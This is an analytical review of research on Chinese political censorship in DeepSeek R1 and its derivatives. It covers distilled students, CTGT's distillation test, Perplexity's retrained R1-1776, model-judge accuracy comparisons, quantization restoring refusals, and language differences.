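Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, also found that models distilled from R1 suppress their reasoning on sensitive topics. Two independent teams have now reported this, so the distilled models probably did inherit some of R1's behaviour, and the low rates in *R1dacted* may hold only for the way that study ran the models. A fairly easy check would be to run the 10,030 prompts through the 70-billion-parameter distilled model twice, once with a template that opens the reasoning section and once without.

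### A pro-government feature in a later student

Researchers can also look for inherited censorship inside a model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of two models into recurring patterns, called features, and picks out those that appear in only one of them. They compared a model derived from R1 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and found a feature in the R1-derived model for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening the feature made the model produce propaganda-like answers, and weakening it removed the censorship.

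DeepSeek built this model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, later than the six students, from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the stricter May 2025 update of R1. The finding also cannot show that the feature came from R1, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar one in Qwen3-8B itself, which refused a question about Tiananmen before they had altered anything. They make no claim about where the features came from. Comparing the two Chinese models directly would be more informative, but they note that their method can work poorly when one model is a retrained version of the other.

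### Distilling from DeepSeek V4 Flash

By 2026, American companies were using Chinese models to train cheaper models of their own, and some US officials worried that the new models would inherit Chinese political positions. In July, Semafor reported on a study by CTGT, a San Francisco company that examines the inner workings of AI models. CTGT had used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, for financial work. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence they existed, but the GPT-OSS model trained with it said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

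CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, which he posted on the forum Hacker News as cgorlla. The test used 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairing separates censorship of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss grim ones. Four model judges from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings. On the main political pairs, the DeepSeek model's scores for the Chinese subject and its match differed by 45 points. Every student's difference was within one point of the difference for the GPT-OSS model it started from.

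The measurement looks careful, but the test was easy to pass. The training data were about finance and contained nothing sensitive about China, as several readers objected under the post. One of them quoted a passage from CTGT's write-up that gives the size of the training set as only 220 prompts. The students never saw a censored answer, so they could have picked up the censorship only through "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In the original experiments, a model trained on number sequences from a teacher that liked owls came to like owls too. But this happened only when both models were from the same family, and cgorlla acknowledges that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's models are not.

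CTGT's result and the Taiwan experiment are therefore compatible. A company that distils a narrow skill from a Chinese model into an American one has little reason to expect political censorship. If it instead collects the Chinese model's answers on all subjects, including politics, the American model could pick up the censorship from a few dozen examples. CTGT's result also does not cover companies that build directly on a Chinese model's parameters, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

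Some press coverage gave the opposite impression. In *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship is leaking into American AI"), Staunstrup (2026) wrote on the Swedish business site Realtid that new research had found that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit its censorship. The research is CTGT's study, and the article links to Semafor's report on it. The article presents what CTGT had suspected before the study as its finding, then adds that the censorship did not always carry over fully. It cites no other study as evidence of a transfer.

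The LessWrong post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes a Qwen model tuned to identify itself as Anthropic's Claude. The model did not adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China. Training a model to take on another's identity, or training it on unrelated data, does not seem to be enough to transfer political behaviour, at least between models from different families.

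cgorlla writes that CTGT will next distil a Chinese teacher into a Chinese model such as Qwen, where he considers a transfer most likely. But Qwen and DeepSeek's models do not share a starting point either, so there is no particular reason to expect subliminal learning between them. If a Qwen student did turn out to censor more after training, CTGT would still have to work out whether it had learned this from DeepSeek or whether the training had brought out tendencies that Alibaba's model already had.

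## R1 compared with Perplexity's R1-1776

Developers can also use further training to remove censorship from a model. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, did this to R1 and released the result as R1-1776 in February 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1-1776, but they concluded that retraining may have made its answers less accurate. Their evidence on censorship is strong for English questions, but their evidence on accuracy is weaker because it consists of two OpenAI models' preferences.

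### How Perplexity retrained R1

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity trained R1-1776. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier that recognizes text on these topics in several languages, used it to select 40,000 prompts, and discarded those that contained personal information. For each remaining prompt, it produced reasoning in R1's usual style followed by a factual answer, then trained R1 on both.

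The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the 40,000 prompts as ones that had already drawn censored responses, whereas DeepLearning.AI mentions only that the classifier rated them as sensitive. If DeepLearning.AI is right, R1 may already have answered some of them without censorship. Perplexity did not disclose where it got the answers it used for training, although it said finding accurate, well-reasoned ones was one of its biggest challenges. If another language model wrote them, R1-1776 could have picked up that model's mistakes and opinions.

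Perplexity ran its own tests of R1-1776. According to the model's Hugging Face page, it used a multilingual set of more than 1,000 examples, and human annotators and model judges rated how often a model evaded the question or gave an overly sanitized answer. DeepLearning.AI reports that R1-1776 censored none of the examples, while the original R1 censored about 85%, DeepSeek-V3 about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5%, o3-mini 1% and GPT-4o none.

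The figure for V3 is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, in which V3 censored only about 13% of the prompts that R1 censors. Even if V3 censored all of the 15% of prompts that R1 answered in Perplexity's test, it must also have censored at least 58 of every 85 that R1 censored, or 68%. Perplexity probably applied a stricter standard, counting evasive answers that Naseh and colleagues did not count as censorship, though the languages and hosts may have differed too. Perplexity was also judging its own product, and it did not specify how it divided the work between people and models.

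Perplexity also reported that R1-1776 reasons as well as R1. On three benchmarks of general knowledge, reading and mathematics (MMLU, DROP and MATH-500), the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point. On AIME 2024, R1-1776 scored 79.8% and R1 80.96%, a difference of less than one question.

All four benchmarks are in English. Microsoft also retrained R1, for much the same purpose, and reports on the page for its version, *MAI-DS-R1*, that R1-1776 did significantly worse on a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese. Microsoft had an interest in making a rival look bad, but the result is plausible because retraining can damage abilities that the developer does not test.

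### No censored answers to 10,030 questions

Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 English prompts to R1-1776 through Perplexity's API. The model gave no stock answers and no refusals, with or without reasoning. If the team classified the answers correctly, the true rate of such responses to similar questions is very likely below 0.03%.

After the team induced the original R1 to reason before answering, it still censored 215 of the prompts (2.14%). It refused 13 without reasoning, and reasoned about the other 202 before refusing or giving a stock answer.

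Naseh and colleagues question whether retraining such a large model is worth the expense when making R1 reason first achieves nearly the same result at almost no cost. That is a fair point for a researcher who wants answers from R1, but a company serving the public might not accept two failures in every hundred sensitive questions.

### The comparison of accuracy

To compare the accuracy of R1-1776 and R1, the team drew 600 prompts from its set, with 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3, each judged which model's answer was more factually accurate. R1 had been made to reason first, so its answers were not its usual stock paragraphs. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer 349 times (58.17%), and o3 chose it 375 times (62.5%).

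In one example, R1-1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false and chose R1's answer, which traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and mentioned his role in founding the China Democracy Party. The errors are serious, but this is the only pair of answers that Naseh and colleagues discuss, so it cannot show how often R1-1776 makes such errors.

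The team also asked GPT-4.1 whether R1's or R1-1776's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 chose R1's in 69.83% of cases.

Chance cannot explain these results. A judge with no preference would choose each model about 300 times in 600. The standard error, or the typical variation due to chance, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 600, which is about 2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's 58.17% is four standard errors above 50%, which would happen by luck less than once in 10,000 tries, and o3's figure is six standard errors above. It is unclear whether the comparison with o3-mini-high used the same 600 prompts or all 10,030, but 69.83% is too high to be due to chance in either case.

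This calculation rules out only an unlucky draw of prompts. If the judges had a systematic bias, using more prompts would not remove it.

### How far to trust the judges

Model judges often favour an answer because it comes first or is longer. Naseh and colleagues report no control for either bias and do not print the judges' instructions for this comparison. Such a bias could be large enough to matter. Suppose the two models were equally accurate, the team always showed R1's answer first, and GPT-4.1 chose the first answer whenever it could not tell the two apart. If that happened on 16% of the pairs, R1 would win those plus half of the rest, for a total of 58%. For o3, undecided pairs would have to make up 25%. The team could have checked for order bias by showing each pair in both orders.

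The judges and the reference model also come from the same company. Models that share training data and methods may make the same mistakes, so agreement between GPT-4.1 and o3 is weaker confirmation than agreement between models from different developers. Naseh and colleagues report no human check. In the Qin example, GPT-4.1 gave R1 credit for saying that Qin had signed Charter 08, although he was in prison when it came out in December 2008. He may have signed it later, but a careful human checker would have looked this up.

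Even a perfect judge could not have shown how accurate either model is. It would choose R1 every time if each R1 answer contained one error and each R1-1776 answer contained two, but also if they contained nine and ten. A cautious answer also has an advantage, because with fewer names and dates it has fewer chances to be wrong. R1 could leave out the most damaging facts about an event and still win on accuracy.

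The choice of prompts may have increased the gap. GPT-4o wrote a third of the 600 questions but only a tenth of the full set, and many of its questions were about named individuals. A model is more likely to invent details about a little-known dissident than about Taiwan or Xi Jinping. If most of R1-1776's errors were invented details about little-known people, its disadvantage on questions from social media would be smaller, but the paper gives no results by source.

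The comparison with o3-mini-high is even harder to interpret. Naseh and colleagues suggest that R1-1776 may still be biased because its answers resemble o3-mini-high's less than R1's do. But answers can be similar in length, layout or caution as well as in politics. If o3-mini-high and R1 both called the events of 1989 a crackdown with a disputed death toll, and R1-1776 called them a massacre, GPT-4.1 would rate R1 as closer, but that would not make R1 more neutral. OpenAI's models are also not a fixed standard on China, since their answers can depend on the language of the question, as Osmonbekov reported of GPT-4o.

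Some other evidence suggests that R1-1776's answers are weaker. Microsoft rated how well answers on blocked topics addressed the question, on a scale from 0 to 4, and R1-1776 scored lower than Microsoft's own model. That test measured relevance, not accuracy, and did not show that R1-1776 was worse than R1. Still, Perplexity's retraining may have made R1-1776 more likely to give confident, detailed answers even when it lacked the relevant information. Human experts could test this by checking the individual claims in a hundred pairs of answers.

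### Quantization and the return of refusals

Rager and colleagues tested a smaller model from Perplexity, R1-1776-70B, a retrained version of the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They ran one version that stored each parameter in 16 bits and another that used 8 bits, which halves the memory needed. Companies routinely use this kind of compression, called quantization, to make models cheaper to run.

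The 8-bit version of R1-1776 refused ten groups of topics, including human rights, COVID-19 and China's political system, while the 16-bit version refused none of them. The results were similar in English and Chinese. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version reasoned first and then described pro-democracy demonstrations led mainly by students, intellectuals and workers. The 8-bit version left its reasoning empty and gave the same apology as R1, so retraining had evidently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it.

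Perplexity's own API had the same fault. A company engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that it had been running a quantized version of the model, which censored much more than the version Perplexity had evaluated during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, but until then customers were using a model that did not match the company's published results.

A forum discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers several explanations. One is that quantization rounds away the effects of retraining. For example, if an 8-bit format can store values only in steps of 0.01 and retraining moves a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503, rounding returns it to 0.500. A commenter adds that DeepSeek trained R1 in 8-bit precision, so quantizing R1-1776 may partly restore the original values.

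That addition may be relevant to the full R1-1776, but it fits the 70-billion-parameter model less well. That model began as Meta's Llama, so its original values need not lie on the steps. If retraining moved a parameter from 0.504 to 0.507, rounding the values to 0.50 and 0.51 would increase the change from 0.003 to 0.01. The opening post may explain this model's behavior better, by suggesting that retraining produced a fragile way of avoiding refusals that small numerical errors were enough to break. The participants had not measured how far retraining moved the parameters, but a researcher could do so by comparing the published models.

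### Requests in Chinese

A developer who uses the name xlr8harder also found that R1-1776 refused some requests, in a test of 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall. TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* (20 March 2025) reported that R1-1776 refused a high number of these requests in Chinese, but did not give a figure.

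xlr8harder called this a "generalization failure". On this view, a model that learns to discuss a topic in one language does not fully carry the lesson over to another, and censored training text makes the problem worse in Chinese. Vagrant Gautam, a computational linguist at Saarland University, told TechCrunch that the findings made intuitive sense, and the later experiments by Waight and colleagues support the part about training text.

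Such text is less likely to explain outright refusals, which in R1-1776 are probably left over from R1's own post-training. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, also answered less often in Chinese than in English, so some of the effect may have nothing to do with DeepSeek. Claude had also translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations.

A single exchange on Hugging Face shows another way R1-1776 can fail in Chinese. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, a user called iliang asked it in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. The model's long reasoning included the points that Taiwan has its own government, army and elections, but also instructions to avoid words that might imply independence and to keep to the Chinese government's position. It answered that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times and that reunification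 is historically inevitable.

Another user objected that American diplomatic documents contain similar statements. But in the documents quoted, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position, which is not the same as adopting it, and the documents contain no prediction of reunification. The answer is close to a Type 3 response but does address the question, so GPT-4.1 might not have counted it as censored under the criteria in *R1dacted*.

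### Reconciling the results

The tests used different versions of the model, and most of the conflict between them may come from that.

| Test | Version of R1-1776 | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Unquantized, before release | Several | No censorship in over 1,000 examples |
| xlr8harder | Not reported, by 20 March 2025 | Chinese | Many refusals in 50 requests |
| Rager and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, 8-bit | English and Chinese | Refused ten groups of topics |
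| Rager and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, 16-bit | English and Chinese | Refused none of the ten |
| Naseh and colleagues | Perplexity's API, date not reported | English | No censorship in 10,030 questions |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Eleven languages | Answered about 99.3% of 3,300 prompts |

Naseh and colleagues probably tested Perplexity's service after the fault was fixed. They do not say when they ran the test, but on 23 April 2025, two weeks after the fix, they consulted Perplexity's announcement. The faulty version would also have been very unlikely to answer all 10,030 questions, because hundreds of them must have been about subjects that the 8-bit model refused. Their result is therefore compatible with the quantization finding, but it does not apply to customers who used the service in March.

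The test by xlr8harder predates the repair. If it used Perplexity's API, it probably reached the quantized model, whose lower precision could account for many of the refusals. But lower precision alone would not explain a difference between languages, because the 8-bit model that Rager and colleagues tested refused in English too. Perhaps the retraining had less effect in Chinese, so quantization undid it more easily there.

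Microsoft's result suggests that Chinese is not a major problem for every version. According to the page, Microsoft's model "blocked" 99.3% of samples, matching R1-1776, but this must be a mistake for "unblocked", since the figure is presented as a success. R1-1776 would then have failed on about 23 of the 3,300 prompts. If Chinese was one of the eleven languages and each had about 300 prompts, R1-1776 would have answered 92% of the Chinese prompts even if all 23 failures were in Chinese. Microsoft does not list the languages or their shares, so this is only a rough check.

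The tasks also differed: most of the prompts in *R1dacted* are requests for information, while xlr8harder asked for essays criticizing the government, and a model may explain a criticism more readily than write one. Model size may have differed too, since Rager and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter model themselves but do not specify which size Perplexity's service used. A researcher could separate these effects by giving the full R1-1776 the same questions and essay requests in English and Chinese, at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

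### Whether R1-1776 is still available

Perplexity released R1-1776 both as a download and through its API. OpenRouter's listing *Perplexity* (2025) still included the model in November 2026, but without the price shown for most of Perplexity's current text models, so R1-1776 no longer seems to be for sale there. The parameters were still on Hugging Face in late 2025, when the site listed about 57,000 downloads in a month.

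Anyone repeating the comparison will probably have to download the model and run it. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs about 1,340 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as at 8 bits. Hugging Face also lists 12 quantized versions, which need less memory, but researchers would have to test each one separately for censorship.
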